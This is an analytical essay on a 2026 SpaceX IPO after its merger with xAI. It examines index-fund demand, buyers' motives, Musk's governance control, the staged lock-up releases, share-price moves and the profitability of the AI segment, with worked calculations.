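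This left fewer shares for sale than the 5% float implies. If every small investor had held on, about a fifth of the float would have been off the market in the first weeks. Some certainly sold anyway, since the penalty is only a lost chance at future IPOs, but there is no public count of how many. Still, the rule makes the early price weaker evidence of conviction, because owners who held on to avoid the penalty can't be distinguished from those who believed in the company.

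### The charge of a wealth transfer

George Pearkes, an investment strategist in Gardner's film, called the sale "a way to transfer wealth from ordinary people" saving for retirement to people like Musk. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, collected similar complaints, including one from the former trader Vivian Tu that small buyers were "just some rich guy's exit strategy". The argument is that index rules make pension savers buy at an inflated price while insiders sell.

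Vanguard replied on 21 July, in *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026), that SpaceX made up about 0.3% or less of most of its index funds. A few held more, including the Extended Market fund, at 1.19%. That fund buys US companies outside the S&P 500, and it could hold SpaceX because S&P had kept the company out of that index.

The reply is right that an individual saver's loss would be small. If SpaceX was worth only $63 a share, as Morningstar estimated, someone who held $57 of it at the offer price had overpaid by about $30. But those losses add up across millions of accounts. At the same valuation, the $13.3 billion of SpaceX stock that index ETFs held in July was worth $5.7 billion, which is $7.6 billion less.

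At first, that money went to investors who had bought shares in the IPO and resold them, because lock-ups stopped nearly all insiders from selling. SpaceX was worth about $2.4 trillion, or a little over $180 a share, when funds tracking CRSP's indexes bought on 18 June. A fund manager or small investor who had paid $135 a share in the IPO and sold to them that day made a profit of about a third.

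Insiders could sell many of their shares only as their lock-ups ended. The charge is more serious for those sales, because index funds have to buy more as the float grows. Nasdaq adjusts for new tradable shares every quarter, and *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the September review had already raised the funds' holdings. Social Europe claimed that index funds took about 25% of the shares at the IPO and would have to absorb another $200 billion if the float reached 50%. If the funds' share is instead 14%, as Morningstar estimated, they would have to buy about $110 billion more at the offer price. Other investors would then have to choose to buy about six shares for every one that index funds bought from insiders.

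Vanguard's small weights in 2026 therefore offer no lasting protection. Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX. If everyone else's shares became tradable and the price stayed at $135, the SpaceX holding in that $50,000 account would rise from $57 to about $680.

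## Whether investors were buying AI, Starlink or Elon Musk

Index funds had bought only about 14% of SpaceX's tradable shares by July, so most of the demand came from investors who didn't have to buy the stock. The sale is evidence of demand for AI only if those investors wanted to own AI. They might have wanted Starlink and tolerated the AI business, or wanted a share in anything Elon Musk ran. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

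| Explanation | What buyers should care about most | What to expect when other AI developers sell shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Computing contracts, new data centres and Grok | Strong demand, even for companies with large losses |
| Starlink | Subscribers and profit | Weak demand unless the company also has a profitable business |
| Musk | Whether he stays and how he spends his time | Weak demand, however good the company's AI is |

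Many buyers probably had more than one of these reasons, so the question is how much of the price each can account for.

### How much of SpaceX was AI

AI made up anything from a sixth of SpaceX to nearly all of it, depending on the measure.

| Measure | AI | Whole company | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 17% |
| Value in the February 2026 merger | $250 billion | $1.25 trillion | 20% |
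| Market that SpaceX claimed it could sell to | $26.5 trillion | $28.5 trillion | 93% |

The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) and Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI* (2026). Some accounts wrongly put xAI's value at $125 billion, which would make it 11% of the combined company and bring the total to $1.125 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share they owned.

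None of these percentages measures what buyers in June were paying for. The revenue figure covers a past period and includes the social network X, Musk controlled both sides of the merger, and SpaceX produced the market estimate itself.

The merger does allow a rough upper limit, if one accepts its $1 trillion for rockets and Starlink. SpaceX's valuation rose by about $515 billion between February and the offer, and $75 billion of that was new cash. If buyers were paying the other $440 billion entirely for AI, then AI's share of the offer valuation was

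(250 + 440) ÷ 1,765 ≈ 39%.

Morningstar's figures imply that AI and more distant projects made up 66% of SpaceX's value, and CFRA put AI's share at 71%. The gap comes mainly from different valuations of the rest of the company, as Morningstar valued rockets and Starlink at only about $0.6 trillion. Even the $1 trillion may have included some hope for AI, since SpaceX had told shareholders in December 2025 that an IPO would help pay for data centres in space.

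### Evidence that buyers wanted AI

SpaceX was "marketing itself to IPO investors as an artificial intelligence play", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Only a few months earlier it had mainly been a rocket and satellite business, as Tully (2026) noted in *How Elon Musk rewrote SpaceX’s story*.

By the first day of trading, some investors had come to see AI as the main source of SpaceX's future growth. Fortune (2026) asked Hemanth Golla, whose venture fund High Circle Capital had invested early, what would make SpaceX more valuable. Golla pointed to the computing contracts with Anthropic and Google and did not mention Mars. Chanos thought the price was far too high, but he agreed that it depended on AI. "The entire valuation rests on xAI's progress," he told Mac and Isaac.

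Golla's reason is not quite a reason to fund AI developers, though. Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX to use its chips, so a shareholder who values those contracts is betting that other companies will keep spending on AI. The same investor could be keen to own SpaceX but unwilling to own Anthropic, which has to pay for the chips.

### Starlink as the business that carried the losses

Cautious investors could value Starlink by conventional methods. In 2025 its revenue grew by 50% and its operating profit by 120%, to $4.4 billion, according to SpaceX. That profit offset most of the AI loss, so a buyer could see xAI as an expensive bet attached to a fast-growing company that would survive if the bet failed.

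Chad Anderson, who runs the investment firm Space Capital and had backed SpaceX for a decade, called the company cheap at roughly $2 trillion. He argued that investors had underpriced the whole space economy for years (Ehsan, 2026, *A 10-Year SpaceX Investor Says the $2 Trillion Price Tag Is Still Too Cheap*). Anderson had an obvious interest in a high price, but his argument shows that an investor could be enthusiastic about SpaceX for reasons that had little to do with Grok.

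By early 2026, however, Starlink's profit was growing much more slowly. SpaceX reported that the segment's first-quarter operating profit rose 15%, from $1,033 million to $1,188 million. Starlink had 105% more subscribers than a year earlier, but the average subscriber paid 23% less, mostly because SpaceX had expanded abroad and added cheaper plans.

The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, about 400 times Starlink's 2025 operating profit. Starlink is a good explanation for why investors tolerated the AI losses, but not for why they accepted such a high valuation.

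### Paying for Musk

Ross Gerber, whose investment firm Gerber Kawasaki owned SpaceX shares, told Mac and Isaac that the IPO would test investors' faith in Musk and that "people are paying a trillion dollars for Elon."

Gerber was alarmed that SpaceX's valuation had more than quadrupled in 13 months, from $400 billion to $1.77 trillion, but Fortune (2025) dates the $400 billion valuation to July 2025, 11 months before the debut. Revenue grew by only a third in 2025, so Gerber thought something other than business results must explain most of the increase.

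Part of the increase came from new shares, including those that SpaceX issued to buy xAI, so the share price is a better guide to how investors' opinions changed. SpaceX split each share into five in May 2026, so the earlier prices here are one-fifth of the originals.

| Date | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $400 billion | $42 |
| December 2025 | About $800 billion | $84 |
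| February 2026, before adding xAI | $1 trillion | About $105 |
| June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | $135 |

The February price is an estimate that assumes the share count had not changed since December. It is consistent with the average of $105.32 a share that SpaceX paid to buy back some Class A shares in the spring.

An investor's share therefore roughly tripled in price, and about two-thirds of the gain came before SpaceX owned xAI. This timing counts against the idea that xAI's own business drove the rise. The size of the rise is also a problem for Gerber's view, because Musk ran SpaceX throughout and his presence alone can't explain why the price tripled in less than a year. The IPO let millions of his admirers buy shares easily for the first time, which might explain some of the increase in June, but not the earlier gains in private sales.

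Gerber's trillion dollars is close to the $990 billion gap between the offer valuation and Morningstar's first estimate of $780 billion. The gap is only $470 billion against Damodaran's valuation. Calling the whole gap a Musk premium assumes that the valuers were right about everything else. Some of it could equally be optimism about AI.

The direct evidence on buyers' motives consists mostly of interviews, which can't show how common each motive was. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, law professors at Harvard and Tel Aviv University, cite a CNBC programme on Musk's admirers and the IPO, in which one small investor said, "It's hard to bet against Elon Musk in whatever he does." A portfolio manager said the shares traded at a premium because of Musk's vision. Professionals' motives matter more, since individuals received only about a fifth of the shares.

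Faith in Musk is also hard to separate from faith in AI. Someone who expects SpaceX to put data centres in orbit probably believes it because Musk's engineers landed and reused rockets when others thought they couldn't. His record in AI and social media is much weaker. Mac and Isaac recall that when he was buying Twitter in 2022, he predicted its revenue would pass $26 billion by 2028. In 2025 SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes Twitter, now called X, brought in $3.2 billion.

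### What Musk's control could cost other shareholders

Musk has about 82% of the votes but owns about 42% of the shares. Only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of those shares. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which investment officials objected that the two share classes violate the principle of "one share, one vote".

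SpaceX also lets him vote his 1.3 billion restricted shares before he has earned them. Their share of all votes is

(1.302 billion × 10) ÷ 64.3 billion ≈ 20%.

Musk would still have a large majority without them.

Shareholders can't easily go to court either. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone who sues on the company's behalf to own at least 3% of its shares, alone or as part of a group. At the offer price, a 3% stake was worth $53 billion, equal to about 70% of the shares in the original sale. Nell Minow of the governance firm ValueEdge Advisors said the IPO "extinguishes shareholder rights entirely", Fortune (2026) reported.

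Supporters of such structures argue that visionary founders need protection from short-term pressure, according to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), Bebchuk and Kastiel accept for the sake of argument that Musk is the best person to run SpaceX, but still see several ways for other shareholders to lose. He could take a business opportunity for himself, which the company's charter explicitly allows, or arrange deals between SpaceX and his other companies on terms that suit him. He could spend most of his time elsewhere, as he did at Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later working for the US government. He also might no longer be the right leader at 74 or 84.

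Musk's control of SpaceX has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends that unequal voting rights expire 7 to 15 years after an IPO, according to the National Law Review.

The risk grows if Musk sells shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, consider a decision that gives him a private benefit B but costs all shareholders together a loss L. If he owns a fraction α of the company, he bears αL of the loss, so he comes out ahead whenever

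B − αL > 0, or L < B ÷ α.

If a decision gave Musk a private benefit of $100 million, he would gain from it with 42% of the shares as long as it cost the company less than about $240 million. But he could keep control with far fewer shares. If he were the only remaining holder of Class B shares, he would need just over one of them for every ten Class A shares, or about 9.1% of the company. With that stake, he would gain from the same decision as long as it cost SpaceX less than about $1.1 billion.

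One objection is that Musk already pays for bad governance, because investors who expect it to lose them money will offer less for the shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that he bears only part of that cost, and SpaceX's other early owners bear the rest. If a founder owns 40% of the shares and the structure gives him $100 million but lowers the company's value by $200 million, he loses $80 million on his shares and still comes out $20 million ahead.

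Bebchuk discloses that he had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla, but the arithmetic does not depend on his opinion of Musk. Musk's lock-up lasts 366 days, so the danger from share sales was not immediate. His restricted shares also give him a reason to stay and to raise SpaceX's market value.

The xAI merger was the kind of deal that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel, but by Morningstar's figures, SpaceX's shareholders did not overpay. SpaceX paid for the merger in shares, so only the two companies' relative values matter. xAI's owners received 20% of the combined company, and Morningstar's first estimate in June attributed 22% of its value to AI. Anthropic had agreed to rent SpaceX's chips before that estimate, so xAI may have been worth less in February.

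Despite these terms, investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer, at a price well above independent valuations. That fits the Musk explanation better than the other two. Investors who only wanted Starlink or data centres had good reason to fear that Musk would divert business to his other companies, while his admirers might see his freedom as an advantage.

### Earlier sales of shares in AI companies

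Other AI companies with heavy losses had gone public before SpaceX. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, listed in March 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026.

| Company | Raised in IPO | Net loss, last full year reported before the IPO | First-day change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $1.5 billion | $0.86 billion | 0% |
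| Zhipu | $0.56 billion | About $0.41 billion | +13% |
| MiniMax | $0.62 billion | $0.47 billion | +109% |
| SpaceX | $75 billion | $4.9 billion | +19% |

CoreWeave is the closest match for the part of SpaceX that rents chips to Anthropic and Google, and investors' first reaction to its shares was a poor guide to what they would pay three months later. The company had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but demand was weak and it sold 37.5 million at $40, which was also the price at the end of the first day of trading. By late June 2025 the shares had more than quadrupled. By the end of the year they had lost over half of their peak value but were still well above $40.

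Zhipu and MiniMax are closer to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they earn money from AI models. They listed one day apart in the same city, but one rose 13% on its first day of trading while the other doubled. First-day gains depend on much more than investors' general appetite for AI, which is another reason not to read much into SpaceX's 19% gain.

CoreWeave, Zhipu and MiniMax together raised about $2.7 billion, and SpaceX raised $75 billion, 28 times as much. A small group of enthusiasts can supply $600 million but not $75 billion, so commentators had good reason to call SpaceX the first large test. But people who bought shares in the three smaller companies were clearly choosing to invest in AI, because those companies had no satellite business or Musk to attract them. When SpaceX went public, no purely AI company had yet tried to raise money on that scale.

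## What the share price did after the debut

SpaceX's shares peaked on 16 June, their third day of trading, and by early August they had lost almost half their value. They were back above $150 at the end of September and have since traded both above and below the $135 offer price. On 4 December they closed at $132.01, 2% below the offer price.

Investors' returns depended mainly on when they bought. On 4 December, those who had received shares in the IPO and kept them were down 2%. Those who had bought at the first exchange trade, at $150, were down 12%, and those who had bought at the 16 June close were down 35%.

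Reports of these moves often mix closing prices with the day's highs and lows, which may last only seconds. On 16 June the high was $24 above the close, a difference of more than $300 billion in market capitalisation.

| Date | Closing price | Notable price during the day | Close compared with $135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | High of $176.52 | +19% |
| 16 June | $201.80 | High of $225.64 | +49% |
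| 22 June | $154.60 | Low of $154.00 | +15% |
| 23 June | $156.11 | Low of $147.11 | +16% |
| 30 June | $170.86 | | +27% |
| 15 July | $135.27 | About $134, the first trade below $135 | +0.2% |
| 31 July | $108.37 | | −20% |
| 4 August | $125.33 | | −7% |
| 5 August | $108.27 | Low of $106.66 | −20% |
| 31 August | $143.69 | | +6% |
| 30 September | $150.86 | | +12% |
| 30 October | $134.72 | | −0.2% |
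| 3 December | $138.74 | | +3% |
| 4 December | $132.01 | Low of $130.69 | −2% |

The June prices come from Fusion Media's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, those for the week of the August results from Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, and the month-end prices for July to September from Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*. The shares were at about $126 on 17 July, and their lowest price before the August results was $104.83.

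Trading was very heavy at first, with 522 million shares changing hands on 12 June, equal to 82% of the shares in the offering. Professional traders can buy and sell the same share many times in a day, so this doesn't mean 82% of IPO buyers sold. By 2 July, daily volume had fallen to 61 million shares.

### Why the shares fell in June and July

SpaceX's shares had their largest one-day fall of June on Monday the 22nd, when they lost 16.4% and the company's market capitalisation dropped by about $400 billion. SpaceX sold its $25 billion of bonds the next day. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) later named concern about debt-funded AI spending as one reason for the shares' decline.

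The bond sale is a weak explanation for a loss of that size. The loss was 16 times the amount borrowed, and most of the new debt replaced an old loan. Combs (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* that the shares touched $147.11 at the opening on 23 June, but they ended that day 1% higher. At most, the sale reminded investors how much more money SpaceX would need.

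A simpler explanation is that the price had risen too far in the first week. By 16 June it was 49% above the offer price, although little had changed in the business since the offering. The fall on 22 June brought it back to slightly below its first-day close. Daniela Hathorn, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, told The Straits Times that investors were taking profits, reconsidering the valuation and unwinding very optimistic bets. This explanation fits the prices, but it would fit almost any rise followed by a fall, and there is no public record of who sold or why.

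The wider market doesn't explain SpaceX's share price moves in June. StatMuse lists SpaceX's closing prices beside those of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the companies on the exchange. The Composite is a reasonable stand-in for the Nasdaq-100 because the same giant technology companies dominate both. From 11 to 16 June, SpaceX rose 49% and the Composite rose 2%. Over the next two trading days, SpaceX fell 8% while the Composite gained 0.5%.

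Interest rates became a common explanation in July, when investors feared that the US Federal Reserve would raise them. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay now for profits in the 2030s, but the effect is fairly small. If an investor wants a return of 9.8% a year instead of 9.3% over the nine and a half years to the end of 2035, the price they will pay changes by a factor of

(1.093 ÷ 1.098)^9.5 ≈ 0.96,

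or a cut of about 4%. The cut would be larger if higher rates also made investors in 2035 pay less for each dollar of profit. But from the 16 June close to the 15 July close the shares fell 33%, and rates would have hurt other technology companies too.

Little evidence supports two other suggested causes of the July fall, a scrubbed Starship launch and Chinese progress with reusable rockets. None of the analysts The Straits Times quoted on the fall mentioned either, though investors were waiting for Starship's 13th test flight. Steve Sosnick, of the broker Interactive Brokers, thought the problem was a lack of recent news to remind people why they had bought the shares.

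SpaceX's share price fell 46% between the close on 16 June and the close on 5 August. The Nasdaq-100 did not fall that far, so general weakness in technology shares can account for only part of the drop.

### The August results and the autumn

SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a public company on 4 August. Revenue had nearly doubled and was well above analysts' forecasts, yet the shares fell 13.6% the next day.

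Most of that drop happened before trading began on 5 August, when the shares opened at $112.37, 10% below the previous close. Overnight news moves a price in this way, so the results, or what investors read into them, are a likely cause. But the shares had also gained 16% in the previous two trading days, and the drop returned them almost exactly to their price at the end of July. Investors seem to have bought shares in the hope of even better results, then sold them when the results fell short.

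By the end of August the price had risen by a third, to $143.69. This recovery is harder to explain than the fall. Index funds had to buy more shares in September, but the largest part of the rise came before then.

The next big fall came in the last week of October. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026) linked it to reports that Goldman Sachs's clients were selling more shares than they bought in a global group of AI companies. This is better evidence than most because it is based on actual trades, though only by one bank's clients.

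In November, explanations for the share price focused on AI. On the 20th, SpaceX fell about 5% and again traded below $135. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk*, attributed the drop to reports that lenders objected to Musk's plan to send AI chips into orbit. Rocket Lab fell 3% the same morning, and AST SpaceMobile, which builds satellites for mobile phone service, also slipped. Neither company had borrowed against SpaceX's chips, so some of the selling may have been about space companies in general.

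Five days later, The News International's *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (2026) cited worries about the AI computing business and talk of a merger with Tesla. It also described an internal SpaceX forecast of 77 gigawatts of computing in orbit by 2031. In March SpaceX had one gigawatt, all on the ground. The merger talk raises a separate worry about what Musk might do with his control of the company, so a shareholder could like SpaceX's AI plans and still sell because of a possible merger.

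The 4 December fall has the clearest connection to AI as a whole. According to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, new revenue figures from OpenAI had revived doubts about demand. The Nasdaq's 586-point drop would be about 2.2% at its mid-June level. SpaceX fell with other technology shares, but its 4.9% drop was more than twice as large.

### Who could sell, and when

Almost no insider could sell before 6 August, so the fall in June and July came from selling by people who had bought in the IPO or on the exchange, along with any short sellers. Many investors expected insiders' later sales to push the price down further.

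A standard lock-up lasts 180 days. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, says in *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year* (Gerut, 2026) that this makes the people who know a company best hold their shares through at least one earnings report. The drawback is that many shares can reach the market at once on day 181.

SpaceX instead released shares in stages. According to SpaceX, the existing shares fall into three groups:

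- About 4.7 billion shares that become saleable in steps over 180 days. Most employees and smaller early investors are in this group.
- About 1.8 billion shares that belong to certain larger shareholders. These become saleable between early 2027, after the fourth-quarter results, and the summer of that year.
- Musk's 6.4 billion shares, including 350 million that he can obtain through options. He can sell none of them for 366 days and then all of them at once, on 12 June 2027.

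The prospectus schedules the first group's releases in days from 11 June and ties some of them to quarterly results. Webull, a broker, gives most of the calendar dates.

- 6 August, two trading days after the second-quarter results: up to 911.5 million shares
- 20 August and 9 September: up to 319.0 million each time
- 10 September: up to 59.1 million held by affiliates, meaning directors, executives and others with influence over the company
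- 24 September, 9 October and 24 October: up to 328.4 million each time
- Late October, two trading days after the third-quarter results: up to 1.3 billion
- 8 December: everything left in the group, up to 797.6 million

The late-October release was 28% of the group, or up to 1.3 billion shares. Some reports gave it as 911.5 million, but that is the figure for the August release, which was 20% of the group. The two are easy to confuse because both follow quarterly results.

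The exact day of the October share release depends on when SpaceX published its results. Equibles, which summarises company filings, dates the quarterly report to 22 October. If the results came out that evening, holders could sell from Monday 26 October. The 328.4 million shares due for release on Saturday 24 October would also have reached the market that Monday, bringing the total to about 1.6 billion.

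The December release is larger than it might have been because the share price was low in the summer. Holders could have sold another 455.8 million shares in August if SpaceX had closed at $175.50 or more (30% above the offer price) on at least five of the ten trading days up to its first results. It had closed that high on only four days, all in June, so those shares stayed locked until 8 December.

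US securities rules also limit each affiliate's sales in any three months to 1% of the Class A shares (about 74 million shares) or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is higher.

Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital called this one of the most complicated lock-ups the firm had ever seen, and told Gerut that releasing all the shares at once "could be catastrophic to the share price" if everybody wanted to sell. Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown who works on public listings, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that it was probably better for the market not to have "one big lock-up cliff". But the stages also let insiders sell sooner. Buyer said she had never seen such a large share of a company become saleable before the 180 days were up.

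### Whether insiders flooded the market

Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027* warned that nearly 6 billion more shares could reach the market before Musk could sell his own. By the end of October, up to 3.9 billion shares had become eligible for sale, six times as many as SpaceX sold in the IPO.

SpaceX's share price rose even as more shares became tradable. It closed at $108.27 on 5 August, the day before the first release of shares. That release more than doubled the number of tradable shares, and another followed on 20 August, yet the price ended the month 33% above its 5 August close. The shares gained another 5% in September, when there were three more releases.

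October fits the warning better, because the shares fell 8.7% in the week when the largest release probably took place. But most of the fall came after Wednesday, and insiders rushing to sell would more likely have started on Monday morning. The shares had closed at about $147.50 on Friday 23 October. They were still at $145.23 on Wednesday 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Goldman's clients also sold AI shares that week, and news came that SpaceX would lease about $40 billion of chips and related equipment, so the release was at most one cause among several.

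The simple form of the prediction was wrong, at least up to early December, but a weaker form could still be right. Investors knew the dates in advance, so some may have sold in July to get out before the insiders, which would have pushed the price down before the first release. The price might also have recovered further if fewer shares had become saleable. Holders who were free to sell did not necessarily do so. Hans Tung, an early SpaceX investor, expected some to keep their shares for the long run and others to sell a little at each stage. No public count shows how many sold.

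The releases also test the argument that a small free float inflated the price in June. If investors had paid $135 mainly because shares were scarce, a roughly sevenfold increase in tradable shares should have pushed the price well below that, but on 4 December it was 2% lower. Good news about revenue may have offset part of the effect. Still, scarcity seems to explain the jump to $201.80 better than it explains the offer price.

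This evidence doesn't cover the biggest holders. The second group can't sell until after the fourth-quarter results, expected on 25 February 2027 according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, and Musk holds more shares than all those released in 2026. Jay Ritter told Gerut he would not be surprised if Musk sold none of them.

### What a price below $135 can show

SpaceX received $85.7 billion in June, and later changes in its share price could not reduce that amount. "The big thing is Elon got his US$85 billion," Justus Parmar, whose firm Fortuna Investments owns SpaceX shares, told The Straits Times on the day the shares first traded below the offer price.

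A lower price does make the next round of funding more expensive. If SpaceX sold shares to raise all of the $84 billion a year that Morgan Stanley expected it to need, it would have to issue each year

at $135: $84 billion ÷ $135 ≈ 622 million shares, or 4.7% of the company

at $108.27: $84 billion ÷ $108.27 ≈ 776 million shares, or 5.9% of the company.

Even at its August share price, SpaceX would have sold only about one percentage point more of the company each year than at the offer price. This assumes that investors would have bought that many shares at the market price, which is less certain after a fall than after a rise. Those who lost money on the first offering may want a discount on the second.

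The offer price is also an odd threshold for judging investors' support, since SpaceX chose it. A close at $134 would have counted as a success if SpaceX had sold the shares at $100. The independent valuations are a more useful comparison, and even the share price's low of $104.83 was above Damodaran's $100 and far above Morningstar's $63. By Morningstar's figures, 58% of the 5 August closing price still had to come from AI or more distant projects, compared with 66% of the offer price. Investors had become less optimistic about those projects but were still paying a great deal for them.

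New financing is better evidence of investors' willingness to fund AI than the trading price of existing shares. In late October, when its shares were far below their June peak, SpaceX signed a binding deal under which a company managed by the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX. According to Equibles, the expected principal payments total about $40 billion, nearly half of what the IPO raised.

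Lenders were also becoming more demanding. Moadel reported in November that bond buyers were asking for a steep premium, and that lenders wanted to stop SpaceX from launching the chips that served as security for its AI financing. If SpaceX stopped paying, a lender could take back chips in a Memphis data centre and rent them to someone else, but could not recover them from a satellite.

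## Whether the AI spending has begun to pay

SpaceX has published two sets of quarterly results since the sale. AI revenue rose from $0.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.6 billion in the third. The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, made its first operating profit in the third quarter. SpaceX spent $32 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the second and third quarters combined.

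The table is in billions of dollars. Figures for the first two quarters come from SpaceX's August release (2026). Most third-quarter figures come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, whole company | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.58 |
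| Revenue, AI | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating result, AI | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Operating result, Starlink | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| Operating result, whole company | −1.94 | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Net result | −4.28 | −0.54 | 4.4 |
| Capital expenditure, whole company | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Capital expenditure, AI | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

AI overtook Starlink as the largest source of revenue in the third quarter, but Starlink still earned 85% of the operating profit. The rocket business roughly broke even, since in millions

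431 (AI) + 2,367 (Starlink) − 8 (Space) ≈ 2,790.

The AI business is growing faster than the banks expected. It earned $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be $18.5 billion, compared with the $15.6 billion Goldman Sachs forecast.

The profit of $431 million a quarter is small for the money invested. SpaceX spent $52.7 billion on AI assets between the start of 2025 and September 2026, so the annual return is about 3.3%. Chanos expected data centres to earn returns in the low single digits, and this result appears to confirm his forecast.

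The segment's profit is what remains after the cost of developing Grok. Research and development cost the segment $2.2 billion in the second quarter, and adding that amount back to the third-quarter profit would raise the yearly return to about 20%. This overstates the return because it leaves out chips bought before 2025, but it suggests that renting out computing is profitable and that SpaceX spends most of the proceeds on its own models.

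### Why net profit exceeded operating profit

SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion was $1.6 billion more than its three segments earned from operations. The difference must come from interest, gains on investments or tax.

Interest can explain only part of it. SpaceX began the quarter with $100 billion in cash and securities, which at 4% a year would earn about $1 billion in three months. It owed $0.6 billion in interest in the second quarter. If it owed a similar amount in the third, interest added about $0.4 billion to profit, leaving $1.2 billion unexplained. Gains on digital assets are unlikely to account for all of that, because SpaceX's holding was worth only $1.1 billion at the end of June and would have had to more than double in value.

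A tax benefit from buying Cursor is a plausible source of the gain. A company with past losses can use them to reduce tax on later profits, but it can't count that saving as an asset if it doubts it will make those profits. When it buys a business with valuable software, it records a future tax bill on the software. It can then set some of its past losses against that bill and report the saving as income, though this brings in no cash and doesn't recur.

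Whatever its source, the $4.4 billion is a poor guide to whether AI pays, and the operating profit of $431 million is a better one. SpaceX had a net loss of $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Earnings call transcript* (2026), a summary of the company's October call with investors. Gerut gives that loss as $5.5 billion, but $5.5 billion is the change from the 2025 loss to the $4.4 billion profit a year later.

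### How fast SpaceX is using the money

Cash burn reached a new high just as SpaceX went public. Operations brought in $3.47 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $1.05 billion came in the first quarter, so for the second quarter the sum in billions is

18.4 (capital expenditure) − 2.4 (cash from operations) = 16.0.

For the third quarter, adjusted EBITDA can stand in for cash from operations. It was $8.8 billion, which gives

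19.6 − 8.8 = 10.8.

This estimate of cash burn is probably too low, because cash from operations in the first half of the year was only 74% of adjusted EBITDA. At the same ratio, operations would have brought in $6.5 billion in the third quarter, and SpaceX would have burned $13.1 billion. A range of $11 billion to $13 billion for the quarter is reasonable. At that rate, the $85.7 billion from the IPO would last between 20 months and two years.

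The cash balance is still a poor measure of how fast SpaceX is using up money. It fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). This $42.2 billion drop is more than twice the quarter's capital expenditure, so SpaceX probably moved much of the cash into securities, as it had earlier in the year.

Cash burn fell from the second quarter to the third even though capital expenditure rose, which is the best sign in the accounts that the spending is starting to pay for itself. The fall in cash burn may not continue. Gerut cites forecasts collected by S&P Global that SpaceX's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028. At the 2028 rate, all the money from the IPO would cover about five months of capital expenditure.

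The same forecasts show debt rising nearly sevenfold, from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The starting figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include unpaid bills and customer prepayments. Its debt and finance leases were $22.9 billion. If the 2029 figure covers only debt, the increase would be about fifteenfold.

### Who pays for the AI

SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting data-centre capacity to other developers (Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI), according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report. Its AI segment also sells access to Grok, subscriptions and advertising on X, and now Cursor's software.

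The terms announced before the IPO were $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million a month from Google. At those rates the two contracts would have brought in

3 × ($1.25 billion + $0.92 billion) = $6.51 billion

in the third quarter, or 86% of AI revenue. But neither rate fits what SpaceX actually earned.

SpaceX's filing attributes 34.5% of third-quarter revenue to a single AI customer that it calls "Customer B". Bloomberg identified this as Anthropic, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. Anthropic therefore paid for about

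0.345 × $14.58 billion ≈ $5.03 billion

of computing, or $1.68 billion a month, about a third more than the June rate.

Google probably brought in much less than its full rate of $920 million a month, which would have come to $2.76 billion over three months. 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, says that only one customer besides Anthropic accounted for more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue, and that it was probably the US government. If so, Google accounted for at most 10%, or $1.46 billion.

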